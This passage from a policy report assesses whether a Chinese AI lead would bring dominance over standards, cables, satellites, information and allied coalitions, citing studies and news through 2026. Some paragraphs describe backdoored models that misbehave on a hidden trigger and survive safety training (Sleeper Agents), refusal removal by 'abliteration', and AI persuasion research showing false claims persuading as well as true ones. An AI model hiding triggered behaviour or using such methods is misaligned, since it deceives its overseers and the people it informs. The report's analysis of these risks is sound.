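| Chinese convenors of ISO working groups | 75 (2012) | 226 (2021) |
| Chinese members of the ITU | 16 (2013) | 106 (2022) |

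More recent figures come from the Chinese government and state media. From January to August 2026, China led the development of 214 ISO and IEC standards, made 288 new proposals and took charge of 14 committees, according to Chinese state media figures in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Chinese organisations also account for more than 40 per cent of the world's 6G patent applications, according to a Xinhua figure cited in Global Times' *US reported 6G ‘small circle’ unlikely to curb China’s progress* (2026).

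Counts of proposals, patent applications and committee secretariats overstate how much control China has over technical standards. Chinese authorities have offered companies up to a million yuan a year (about $155,000) for leading work on standards, and some rewards require only a proposal, even if it isn't adopted. A patent application may fail, or cover something that never enters the standard. Some committees matter much more than others, and one of the 14 that China took over in 2026 deals with artificial ice and snow landscapes. ISO also expects secretariats to be neutral.

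China's 76 secretariats were only about a tenth of the total. At the IETF, where most of the internet's core protocols are written, 3 per cent of working-group chairs were Chinese in 2021 and 56 per cent were American.

China also does not hold the top posts at the ITU. Zhao Houlin, a Chinese engineer, was its secretary-general from 2015 to 2022, but his successor, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is American. Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026) reports that member states re-elected her in November 2026 with 164 of 173 votes. They also re-elected Seizo Onoe of Japan to run the standards bureau. China won one of the 48 seats on the ITU's council and one of the 12 on the board that hears disputes over radio frequencies.

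However, counting posts can miss the influence gained through good preparation. *Standardisation in practice*, from the Dutch think tank Clingendael, says China gains influence within the rules by submitting complete technical proposals before others are ready. American withdrawal could also help China. Bloomberg's *China Pushes to Fill Trump’s Void Across Range of UN Activities* reports that the number of Chinese staff in the UN system has risen by a third since before the pandemic, to 1,641, while Donald Trump has withheld funds and pulled the US out of dozens of agencies.

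### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. WAICO is based in Shanghai and is outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), though UN secretary-general António Guterres attended the signing. Xi Jinping promised 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, mainly for developing countries.

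Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya among WAICO's founders. No member of the EU or the G7 group of rich democracies signed, and neither did India. WAICO's stated aims are broad, such as making AI safe, fair and beneficial, and nothing made public suggests that it can require members to use Chinese technology.

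WAICO could still help China gather support for its proposals elsewhere. Its founders make up about 15 per cent of the ITU's members, too few to win a vote but easily enough to prevent a consensus. China can therefore block an American proposal the way its opponents blocked New IP.

### Subsea cables

A state that controls a network may be able to listen to the traffic, cut it off, or make others depend on the service and its equipment.

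Subsea cables carry more than 95 per cent of the data that travels between continents. The supplier surveys the seabed, makes the cable and lays it from a ship, with amplifiers every 50 to 100 kilometres to strengthen the light signals. Terminal equipment at each end converts the light into electrical signals. The supplier rarely owns the cable. Groups of telecoms companies own many of them, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon own or share a growing number. A cable normally needs a licence from each country where it comes ashore.

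Fishing gear and anchors cause most of the 150 to 200 subsea cable faults each year. A repair ship lifts the broken ends and joins them with new cable. This usually takes days or weeks, but can take longer if permits are slow. In July 2026 the ITU recommended ways to speed up the laying and repair of cables (Blackman (2026), in *Subsea shift*).

Four companies build most long undersea cables: SubCom of the United States, Alcatel Submarine Networks of France, NEC of Japan and China's HMN Tech, formerly part of Huawei. Reuters, citing the research firm TeleGeography, reported in 2023 that HMN Tech had supplied 18 per cent of the cable length that entered service in the previous four years, but had contracts for only 7 per cent of the length then under development.

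American pressure helps explain the fall. HMN Tech had offered to build SeaMeWe-6, a 19,200-kilometre cable from Singapore to France, for about $500 million, well below SubCom's first bid. Reuters found that American officials warned the telecoms companies buying the cable about possible sanctions on HMN Tech, and offered some of those companies training grants. SubCom won the contract in 2022 for about $600 million. China Telecom and China Mobile left the project, and Chinese state companies later planned a rival cable on a similar route.

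#### Listening

Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that American and British intelligence agencies collected huge amounts of data from subsea cables. There is no public evidence that HMN Tech has built listening devices into its cables. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that American officials had privately warned Google and Meta that Chinese repair ships might tamper with the companies' cables.

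Traffic can also pass through China by mistake. In June 2019 an error at a Swiss data-centre company sent much of Europe's mobile traffic through China Telecom for more than two hours. The incident shows that China could sometimes collect foreign data without tapping a cable, although such errors are common and this one does not prove espionage.

#### Cutting off

China would not need to have built or owned an undersea cable to cut it. In February 2023 Chinese vessels cut both cables to Taiwan's Matsu islands, leaving 14,000 people with very slow internet for weeks, though Taiwan did not establish that the damage was deliberate. In 2025 a Taiwanese court jailed the Chinese captain of a Togo-registered ship for intentionally cutting another cable, but the case did not show that Beijing had ordered it. That year Chinese engineers described a device that could cut cables 4,000 metres down.

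#### Dependence

The effect of losing Chinese-built cables would vary by country. Suppose a country has five equal cables, each half full. If one fails, the other four can carry its traffic. If three fail, the remaining two can carry only 80 per cent of what the country needs. Tonga had only one international cable when a volcanic eruption broke it in January 2022, and repairs took five weeks.

The United States is making sure it does not depend on Chinese cable companies. In June 2026 its telecoms regulator, the FCC, introduced licences for companies that own or run terminal equipment on cables to the United States. Mondaq's *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment On Additional Measures* (2026) explains that companies under Chinese control cannot use the general licence. The FCC worries that operators could disrupt a cable or manipulate its data, according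 to Akin's *FCC Adopts New Submarine Cable Licensing Regime* (2026). Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, replies in *Politicizing submarine cables will limit US digital growth* (2026) that no country can build these systems alone and that the restrictions will slow America's digital growth.

### Satellite internet

China is building several satellite networks to compete with Starlink. The state-owned Guowang is mainly for domestic and security uses, while Qianfan, backed by Shanghai's government, is aimed at foreign customers.

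| Network | Satellites planned | Satellites in orbit | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guowang | About 13,000 | 222 (October 2026) | No public service yet |
| Qianfan | About 15,000 | At least 200 (November 2026) | No published total |
| Starlink | Up to 42,000 | More than 7,700 (November 2025) | More than 9 million (December 2025) |

China planned to launch 310 Guowang satellites in 2026 but had launched only 86 by 10 October, according to Mediasat's *China launches 27th batch of GuoWang internet satellites* (2026). It had launched three more groups by 20 November. Recent groups have typically had nine satellites, while Starlink usually launches 24 to 28 at a time, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Starlink de Musk, la Chine lance son 28e lot* (2026).

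To keep its rights to radio frequencies, Guowang must have 1,300 satellites in orbit by the end of 2029 (Sputnik Türkiye's *Çin uzaya 9 uydu daha gönderdi* (2026)). From October 2026 it would have to launch about 28 a month, three times its pace earlier that year, but it plans to launch 900 satellites in 2027 and 3,600 a year from 2028. Qianfan's target is 1,296 satellites by 2027, according to Life.ru's *Китай вывел на орбиту ещё 18 спутников интернет-системы Qianfan* (2026).

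A satellite operator can cut off its customers more easily than a cable builder can, because it runs the service and can use software to block a single terminal or a whole area. In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine blocked unregistered Starlink terminals, which cut off Russian units that had been using them. Reuters reported in 2025 that Elon Musk had ordered Starlink shut off over part of Ukraine in 2022, but SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

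Once Qianfan has customers, China could do the same to them. The operator could also record who connects, when and from where, and read any unencrypted data. There is no public evidence that it has done either. Ships, remote villages and armies with no other connection would be most at risk, though for now most of them can choose Starlink instead.

### BeiDou

China completed its satellite navigation system, BeiDou, in 2020. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and a receiver calculates its location by comparing signals from at least four satellites. Anyone can use the civilian signals for free. China encrypts a second set of signals, which makes them harder to fake, and reserves them for the PLA and users it approves. Pakistan's armed forces reportedly have access to the encrypted signals.

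BeiDou's navigation receivers send nothing back to the satellites, so China can't use the navigation signals to monitor users. BeiDou's operator can, however, locate people who use its two-way messaging service. A phone app could also report its user's position to a Chinese company, but it could do that just as well using America's GPS.

China could turn off the civilian signals of BeiDou, its satellite navigation system, or make them less accurate, as the United States did with civilian GPS until 2000. Most modern phones combine BeiDou with GPS, Europe's Galileo and Russia's GLONASS, so their owners might hardly notice if one system failed. Foreign forces that guided their missiles with BeiDou's military signals would be much more exposed. Threatening to withdraw access might give Beijing leverage over a country like Pakistan. Given enough time, though, Pakistan could fit receivers for other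 systems.

### What an AI lead could add

AI could help China most with eavesdropping. Much of the internet's traffic is encrypted, and AI offers no known way to break well-designed encryption. But encryption usually doesn't hide who is communicating, when, or how much. In 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that the size and timing of encrypted packets could often reveal whether someone was asking a chatbot about a particular topic. With better AI, China could look for such patterns across millions of connections, or find flaws in encryption software. It could also store encrypted messages now and try to read them later with a quantum computer.

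Governments and companies can add meaningless data to their traffic to hide these patterns, and adopt encryption that should resist quantum computers. The United States published its first standards for such encryption in 2024. China would also have to collect the traffic first, which is harder if a country's data travels over cables and equipment that Chinese companies do not run.

AI could design and test 6G techniques faster than human engineers. Global Times' *6G declaration in Shanghai calls for unified global standards, open cooperation* (2026) reports that the first 6G standards are expected in the first half of 2029. If Chinese companies had clearly better designs by then, other members of standards bodies would have good reason to accept them, and China would own more of the essential patents. Flooding meetings with AI-written proposals would probably achieve less, because delegates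 could refuse to discuss them.

Selling AI and connectivity together could increase dependence the most. The Qianfan satellite network might offer remote schools and clinics a cheap terminal with a Chinese AI service, much as Huawei already sells networks and data centres as a package. A government that wanted to switch providers would then have to replace both at once. China would need many more satellites before it could do this widely. AI might help design reusable rockets to launch them, but engineers would still have to build and test the rockets.

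### One network or two

Countries that distrust Chinese networks have other suppliers for all three systems. In September 2025 damaged cables in the Red Sea slowed Microsoft's cloud service, but the company rerouted the traffic. The United States can also keep Chinese cable companies out of its market, as it did with Huawei's mobile equipment. In July 2026 Politico reported that the United States would launch a partnership with more than 20 allies on secure 6G networks.

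Restricting a rival can weaken the influence of the country that does it. After the United States restricted business with Huawei in 2019, some American companies stopped taking part in standards meetings because they feared that sharing technical information there was illegal. Their absence risked leaving Huawei with more influence, and in 2020 the US government changed its rules so that the companies could return.

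China also has reasons to avoid a complete split. Its phone makers sell worldwide, and incompatible standards would force them to make different versions for different markets. In the Shanghai declaration on 6G, issued in November 2026, Chinese and foreign companies called for unified international standards. That month, all 179 states at the ITU's conference in Doha agreed to support international AI standards and more resilient cables and satellites, according to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026).

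The most likely result is two partly separate systems, with different cables, satellites and equipment suppliers but mostly the same basic protocols. A Chinese AI lead might draw more countries into China's system, especially if its services were much cheaper or better. China could then more easily intercept those countries' communications or cut them off, but the United States, Japan and most of Europe would still send most of their traffic over networks that Chinese companies did not run. In a war, Chinese ships could cut some of the cables serving the United States, Japan and Europe, but the United States and its allies could also cut China's.

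## Influence over what people read and believe

China would gain information dominance if it had lasting control over what people and officials in other countries see and trust. This power differs from control over infrastructure. A company that builds a subsea cable may be able to cut it or listen to it, but it can't control what the people at either end believe. Circulating propaganda also falls far short of information dominance, because a Chinese state video could get a million views abroad and change hardly anyone's mind.

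The Communist Party comes closest to information dominance at home, where it can delete posts and block foreign websites. Abroad it can rarely remove anything, so its messages have to compete with everyone else's. AI could help the Party there by writing messages for millions of people and holding conversations with them. People could also come to rely on Chinese models that omit or slant political subjects.

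### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 paid participants. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their discussion partner was either an AI model or a human, and the researchers did not say which. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic. All the models were American.

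The best human persuaders in most groups could win prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table gives effects relative to the control group, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
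| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human speed and length, AI did no better than the coached debaters and made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

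In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7.

Most of the effect faded. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

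### From the experiment to the field

A propagandist cannot pay millions of foreigners to spend 14 minutes talking to a fake account. If 2 per cent of a country's adults talked to an AI for that long, and it affected them as much as it did the study participants, the shift in average opinion would be about 0.26 points at first and 0.04 points some months later. These figures measure agreement with a policy, and a shift in agreement may not change anyone's vote.

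The most detailed evidence of what Chinese companies are attempting comes from the internal papers of GoLaxy, a Beijing firm with roots in the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Goldstein and Benson published nearly 400 pages of them in *The GoLaxy Documents*. According to The Japan News' *Taiwan Alarmed by China's AI-Driven Election Interference* (2026), the papers describe a system that picks out influential people online and analyses their values, language and regional dialect. AI then creates a false persona likely to appeal to each target and talks to them through a fake account. GoLaxy also compiled profiles of American lawmakers, according to The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025).

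The papers are better evidence of GoLaxy's ambitions than of its results. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) says only that the company "apparently" ran campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing election work, according to a New York Times report archived by the AI Incident Database. However, it began removing references to its national security work from its website after the newspaper contacted it. Most of the dated papers are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so they mainly describe plans made when AI was much weaker.

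GoLaxy belongs to a large industry that mostly monitors opinion inside China for local governments, courts and hospitals. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) reports that the company was short of money and struggled to create fake personas on Facebook. To avoid detection, it ran each persona from a single device in a fixed time zone, which made large campaigns more work. The accounts that researchers traced from its files were at an early stage and did not seem to be running sophisticated campaigns.

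Large networks of fake accounts have often failed to find real readers. In August 2023 Meta removed about 7,700 Facebook accounts belonging to a Chinese network called Spamouflage. About 560,000 accounts followed the network's pages, but Meta thought it had bought some of those pages from spammers, along with their fake followers. In 2025 OpenAI caught Chinese propagandists using ChatGPT to write posts and comments, as well as performance reviews for their bosses, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). If those bosses judge staff by how much they post, AI may increase the volume of propaganda without making it more convincing.

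### Political slant in Chinese models

People choose to ask a chatbot questions, so a slanted model would not have to find an audience the way a fake account does. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones. According to iHLS, it used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI ran downloaded copies on its own computers, so the slant was in the models and not just in a filter on DeepSeek's website.

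CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. But its next test, in late 2025, was more favourable to a Chinese model. CAISI asked Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking a larger set of questions in four languages. The model agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so users writing in those last two languages would have met little of this slant.

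*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)*, a 2025 comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with an OpenAI model, also found that DeepSeek-R1's answers contained the most propaganda in Simplified Chinese, less in the Traditional Chinese that Taiwan uses, and almost none in English.

DeepSeek's answers also vary by subject. In tests described in the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, DeepSeek gave fairly neutral answers about Estonia's independence in 1991 but evasive ones about recent events. It often refused to discuss a Chinese ambassador's claim that former Soviet republics lack effective status in international law. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that when testers asked about Russian atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, DeepSeek added, unprompted, that China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue".

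Slant in Chinese models could affect governments as well as voters if officials used the models for advice. But not every bias in a Chinese model serves Beijing. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan asked models to respond to more than 400 international crises. DeepSeek chose more aggressive responses than some American models did, but it was about as aggressive as Google's Gemini and one of Meta's Llama models.

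### What retraining can remove

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change how it answers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that users can remove a model's refusals by "abliteration", which suppresses the internal activity associated with refusing. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained on about 300 subjects censored in China. Perplexity reported that, in its own tests, the new version answered questions on these subjects and was as good at mathematics as the original.

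Removing a model's refusals only lets it use what it has already learned. If its developer had left an event out of the training data, the new owner would have to add the facts. Retraining also tends to fix only the problems that testers look for. If they asked 1,000 typical questions and found no slanted answers, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a service answering 100 million questions a day would give 300,000 slanted answers.

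A developer could also deliberately hide a bias in a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when the input contained a particular trigger, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. There is no public evidence that a Chinese company has planted a political bias this way. A country that rents a hosted model cannot retrain it at all, and the supplier can change the model's answers overnight.

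### Taiwan's elections

Taiwan should be one of the easiest foreign societies for Chinese propagandists to influence, because the two sides share a language and Taiwan's politics is open and deeply divided. But its voters have long experience of Chinese pressure.

In 2018 Han Kuo-yu of the Kuomintang (KMT), the Taiwanese opposition party that favours closer ties with China, unexpectedly became mayor of Kaohsiung. Audio files leaked in 2025 appear to record a conversation before the election between a Chinese military researcher and the head of a Beijing data company, according to The Japan News. The files strengthened suspicions that China had helped Han. Even if China did help, the benefit was brief, because voters removed him in 2020.

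Before Taiwan's January 2024 presidential election, rumours spread that Lai Ching-te of the governing Democratic Progressive Party had an illegitimate child, according to The Cipher Brief's *China's Disinformation Offensive in Taiwan*. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* (2026) reports that a month earlier GoLaxy had recommended messages that could exploit divisions in Taiwanese opinion. Lai won, but his party lost its majority in parliament.

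China's efforts to influence opinion in Taiwan seem to have grown before the island's local elections of November 2026. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted more than 2.5 million false or disputed Chinese items online in the first nine months of the year, up 48 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026). Beijing has denied interfering in Taiwanese elections. AI-generated videos appeared to show Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei, using drugs, according to Kahawatungu's *Taiwan's opposition fends off Beijing critic to hold Taipei mayoralty*. China had already sanctioned Shen, who was known for organising civil defence courses.

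Some of the disinformation came from inside Taiwan. The Straits Times' *Tackling doubt and distrust* (2026) reports that by mid-November police had handled 251 election-related cases, 145 of which involved Taiwanese suspects. A senior police official said it was hard to tell whether the material came from China.

Shen lost, but the DPP doubled its mayors and county magistrates from five to ten. Sondagio's *Taiwan local elections 2026 results* (2026) puts the DPP's share of the vote at 48.0 per cent, up 6.5 points since 2022, and the KMT's at 46.9 per cent. China clearly did not control the outcome. But the DPP might have done better without Chinese interference, and voters cared mostly about local matters such as housing costs. Small effects can also matter in close races. The DPP won Yunlin county by 173 votes, pending a recount, so the KMT would have won if 87 DPP voters had switched to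 it.

A survey by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, found that supporters of the two main opposition parties were more likely than DPP supporters to believe rumours linked to China. People who got their news from influencers and fan pages were also more likely to believe them, but people may choose sources that match what they already believe. The Foreign Policy Research Institute notes that the survey cannot prove causation and that Doublethink Lab has ties to the DPP. It also argues that China now cares less about promoting a particular story than about weakening trust in Taiwan's government and the will to fight. If so, election results would be a poor measure of China's success.

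### Rival sources and detection

Other parties, journalists and governments can answer a Chinese message, and in most democracies they have far larger audiences than Chinese media do. They can also use AI, and if both sides had equally persuasive models, much of the effect might cancel out, though people who heard only one side could still change their minds.

Distrust of China protects people best when they know who is behind a message. An account posing as a Taiwanese student avoids that distrust until someone exposes it as fake. Labeling messages as AI-written may not help much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive.

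AI can help find fake accounts by comparing their language, timing and contacts, but when most accounts are real, even a good detector wrongly flags many of them. On a platform with 10 million accounts, 100,000 of them fake, a detector that caught 95 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the real accounts would flag 95,000 fakes and 99,000 real people. Someone would have to check the flagged accounts before the platform could safely delete any. Lawfare notes that platforms have also cut back the teams that do this work.

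Fact-checkers usually respond late, and one practitioner quoted in a Taipei Times (2026) commentary compares their work to "doing autopsies". The commentary suggests that AI could increase their capacity somewhat, but that they probably still could not answer every false claim one by one.

### If Chinese assistants became the best

A large Chinese lead might give propagandists the audience they lack. If half of a country's adults discussed politics with a slanted Chinese assistant, and it changed their views as much as AI changed those of the paid participants, average opinion would shift by about 6.5 points at first, with about 1 point remaining months later. Daily use might make the effect last, but nobody has tested that. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies building persuasive AI could gain power because they can decide which positions their models argue for.

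However, a more widely used model would attract more journalists and researchers looking for slant. If they found it, users could switch to an American model that was only months behind, or a government could ban the Chinese one. China would therefore get the most influence from small omissions on subjects that users rarely check. Such omissions might gradually improve China's image, but they could hardly persuade a country to give up its defences.

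### From belief to policy

There is little evidence that even a lasting change in public opinion would give China control over a government's policy. Rodrigo Duterte moved the Philippines closer to Beijing after 2016, although polls found that most Filipinos distrusted China. His successor moved back towards the United States. Both shifts seem to have depended more on the president's own choices than on any change in public opinion of China.

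China might gain most from persuading Americans to stay out of a war over Taiwan. In the wargames, Taipei fell when Taiwan fought alone. If AI persuasion helped elect an American president who would not intervene, China might gain regional dominance with much smaller losses. But its messages would have to outweigh everything else that affects the election, and the president could still change course once fighting began.

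Persuading a country to give up its nuclear deterrent would be harder still. In the early 1980s, millions of West Europeans protested against new American nuclear missiles, mostly because they feared war, though the Soviet Union covertly supported parts of the movement. In the British election of June 1983, the Labour Party promised to get rid of Britain's nuclear weapons and lost heavily. The first American missiles arrived in Britain and West Germany that November.

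## The combined weight of the United States and its allies

The United States would face a stronger China alongside its allies, which include most of Europe and several of China's neighbours. Together, the United States and these allies produce far more than China and own most of the world's AI chips. To dominate the world, China would have to outweigh this coalition or split it.

### Adding up output and military spending

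The United States, the other 31 NATO members, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan will together produce about $73 trillion in 2026 at market exchange rates, compared with about $21.5 trillion for China. At purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries, their combined output is about $90 trillion and China's is $45 trillion. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output at $126 trillion on the first measure and $223 trillion on the second, so the coalition accounts for nearly three-fifths of the total at market rates and about two-fifths at purchasing-power parity. Market rates are a better guide to what a country can buy abroad, while purchasing-power figures are a better guide to what it can build at home with its own workers.

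The coalition also spent about $1.74 trillion on its armed forces in 2025, compared with an estimated $336 billion for China, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026). The table shows the total for each group of states as a multiple of China's.

| States counted | Output at market rates | Output at purchasing-power parity | Military spending |
|---|---|---|---|
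| Coalition plus India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | 3.7 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| The same without India | 3.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Coalition alone | 3.4 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Coalition without Germany, France, Italy and Spain | 2.8 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan | 2.0 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| United States alone | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Coalition without the United States | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

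India makes a large difference only at purchasing-power parity. The two Gulf states make little difference on any measure, although SIPRI has no military figure for the UAE. Losing all of Europe and Canada would matter much more, because the United States and its four Pacific partners together produce barely more than China at purchasing-power parity.

The military column overstates the coalition's advantage. Chinese soldiers and weapons cost less, so a dollar buys more in China. European governments have also raised their spending mainly because of Russia, and few of their ships or aircraft would reach the Pacific. If Russia sided with China, the coalition's advantage in military spending would fall from 5.2 to 3.3 times.

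### Chips, money and the machines that make chips

In AI, most of the coalition's weight is American. According to Epoch AI's data for May 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 per cent, which leaves 10 per cent for every other country. Adding the allies therefore raises the coalition's share from 5 times China's to at most 5.7 times.

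Some comparisons make the gap look far wider. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* describes a congressional letter with a forecast that the Chinese company Huawei would get 200,000 AI processors made in China in 2025, while American companies installed 14 million. That comparison ignores differences between chips and leaves out those that China imported. Smuggling makes China's total even harder to estimate. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* mentions unnamed sources' claims that smugglers had moved 1.5 million Nvidia chips.

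Investment is similarly lopsided. American cloud companies expected to spend $600 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to McGuire, Duffy and colleagues in *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Private AI investment in Britain was only $4.5 billion in 2024, about a twenty-fourth of private AI investment in the United States, according to CFR's *AI's Economic Winners*. Private figures understate China's effort, because CFR estimates that the Chinese government spent $900 billion over a decade on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. China also employs 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers, compared with 32 per cent in the United States.

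The allies contribute most through chipmaking. The coalition has Taiwan's factories and five companies that supply many of the machines advanced chip factories need: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. China buys from all five companies and could not quickly replace them.

### Beckley's measure of net power

The political scientist Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that totals like these exaggerate the strength of poor, populous countries. Such countries use much of their output to feed, police and govern their own people, which leaves less for competing with others. In the nineteenth century, China had a larger economy than Britain and still lost the Opium Wars.

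Beckley therefore multiplies a country's output (GDP) by its output per head, as a rough measure of what is left after these costs. He found that this predicted the winners of past wars and disputes better than output alone. With populations of about 345 million and 1.4 billion, the comparison for 2026 is:

| | Output (trillions) | Output per head | Output × output per head (US = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
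| United States | $32.6 | $94,600 | 100 |
| China, market rates | $21.5 | $15,400 | 11 |
| China, purchasing-power parity | $44.6 | $31,800 | 46 |

On this measure, the United States is about nine times as powerful as China at market rates and about twice as powerful at purchasing-power parity, even though China's economy is larger in those terms. But if AI raised China's output while its population stayed the same, China's score would rise with the square of its output. China could then match the United States by tripling its output at market rates, or by increasing it by about half at purchasing-power parity.

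Critics object that the measure undervalues total industrial capacity. A country's shipyards can build the same warships whether or not its farmers are poor. If China lost the poorer half of its population, and with it a fifth of its output, its score would rise by 28 per cent because output per head would be higher. By Angus Maddison's estimates, Germany would have scored more than twice as high as the Soviet Union in 1940, but the Soviet Union built far more tanks and, with Allied help, won the war between them.

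Beckley's measure is probably more useful for a long peacetime rivalry than for a war in which each side has to replace ships and missiles quickly. It may also become less useful if robots do much of the work, since they do not need pensions or schools.

### Why a coalition is weaker than its total

Unlike China, which has one government, the coalition would need 36 governments to agree on what China had done and how to respond, and then to decide who would pay for the response. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser explained part of the difficulty in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). If one ally's spending protects all of them, each has a reason to let the others spend, and the largest usually pays more than its share.

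China could also threaten one member at a time. Suppose ten equal allies would each gain 10 from a joint restriction on China, but China would impose a loss of 30 on whichever adopted it first. No ally would go first alone. If the other nine each promised to compensate the first with 3, every member would gain 10 and lose 3, so all would benefit. However, the promise has to be credible before China makes its threat, and each ally would prefer the others to pay.

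In 2021, after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under its own name, China blocked Lithuanian goods and pressed foreign companies to stop using Lithuanian parts. Taiwan offered investment and loans, and the European Union brought a trade case against China but suspended it in 2024. When China restricted Australian barley, wine and coal in 2020, exporters in other allied countries gained some of the sales Australia lost. Australia still refused China's political demands, partly because it found other buyers.

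### Whether an AI lead would unite China's opponents

In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt argued that states ally against the greatest threat, which may not come from the strongest state. The threat a state poses depends on its total resources, how close it is, how well it can attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. This explains why so many countries joined the United States against the weaker Soviet Union, and why the United States and its allies can be so much richer than China today without driving most of the world to China's side.

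A Chinese AI lead would increase China's resources and probably its ability to attack. Nearby countries such as Japan, India and the Philippines would be most affected, while for Spain or Brazil the main effect might be cheaper software. How aggressive China's intentions seemed would depend on how it used the lead.

Walt found that states usually resist a threatening power, but he expected them to be more likely to accommodate it if they were weak, lacked dependable allies, or thought concessions would satisfy it. A very large Chinese lead could put many countries in this position at once. A moderate lead would therefore be more likely to unite the coalition, while an overwhelming one might lead its members to make separate deals with China.

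Military budgets already show some resistance to China. According to SIPRI, Japan increased its military spending by 61 per cent between 2016 and 2025 and Taiwan by 59 per cent, close to China's 62 per cent. But China started from a much higher level, so it added about four times as much money as the two combined. South Korea's spending rose by only 30 per cent and Australia's by 18 per cent.

### Japan, Taiwan and the tariff disputes

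Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi did not withdraw her 2025 remark that an attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, even after China restricted exports to Japan. It was less clear how firmly the United States supported her. The Wall Street Journal reported that Donald Trump had advised her not to provoke Beijing over Taiwan, although the Japanese government denied it.

SIPRI notes that Trump has also called on Taiwan to spend 10 per cent of its GDP on defence. That would be about $102 billion a year, more than five times what Taiwan spent in 2025. Taiwan has promised to move towards 5 per cent by 2030. If the United States made its help conditional on Taiwan reaching 10 per cent, Taiwan might spend more, or its voters might decide that American help was not coming.

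Trade disputes have also divided the allies. In 2025 the United States imposed tariffs on Japan, South Korea and the European Union, then negotiated rates of 15 per cent on most of their goods. Canada had copied America's 100 per cent tariff on Chinese electric cars, but in January 2026 it agreed to admit up to 49,000 of them a year at a much lower rate, and China agreed to reduce its duties on Canadian canola. This was a limited accommodation, since Canada stayed in NATO, but it weakened a policy Canada had shared with the United States.

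### The 879,000 chips

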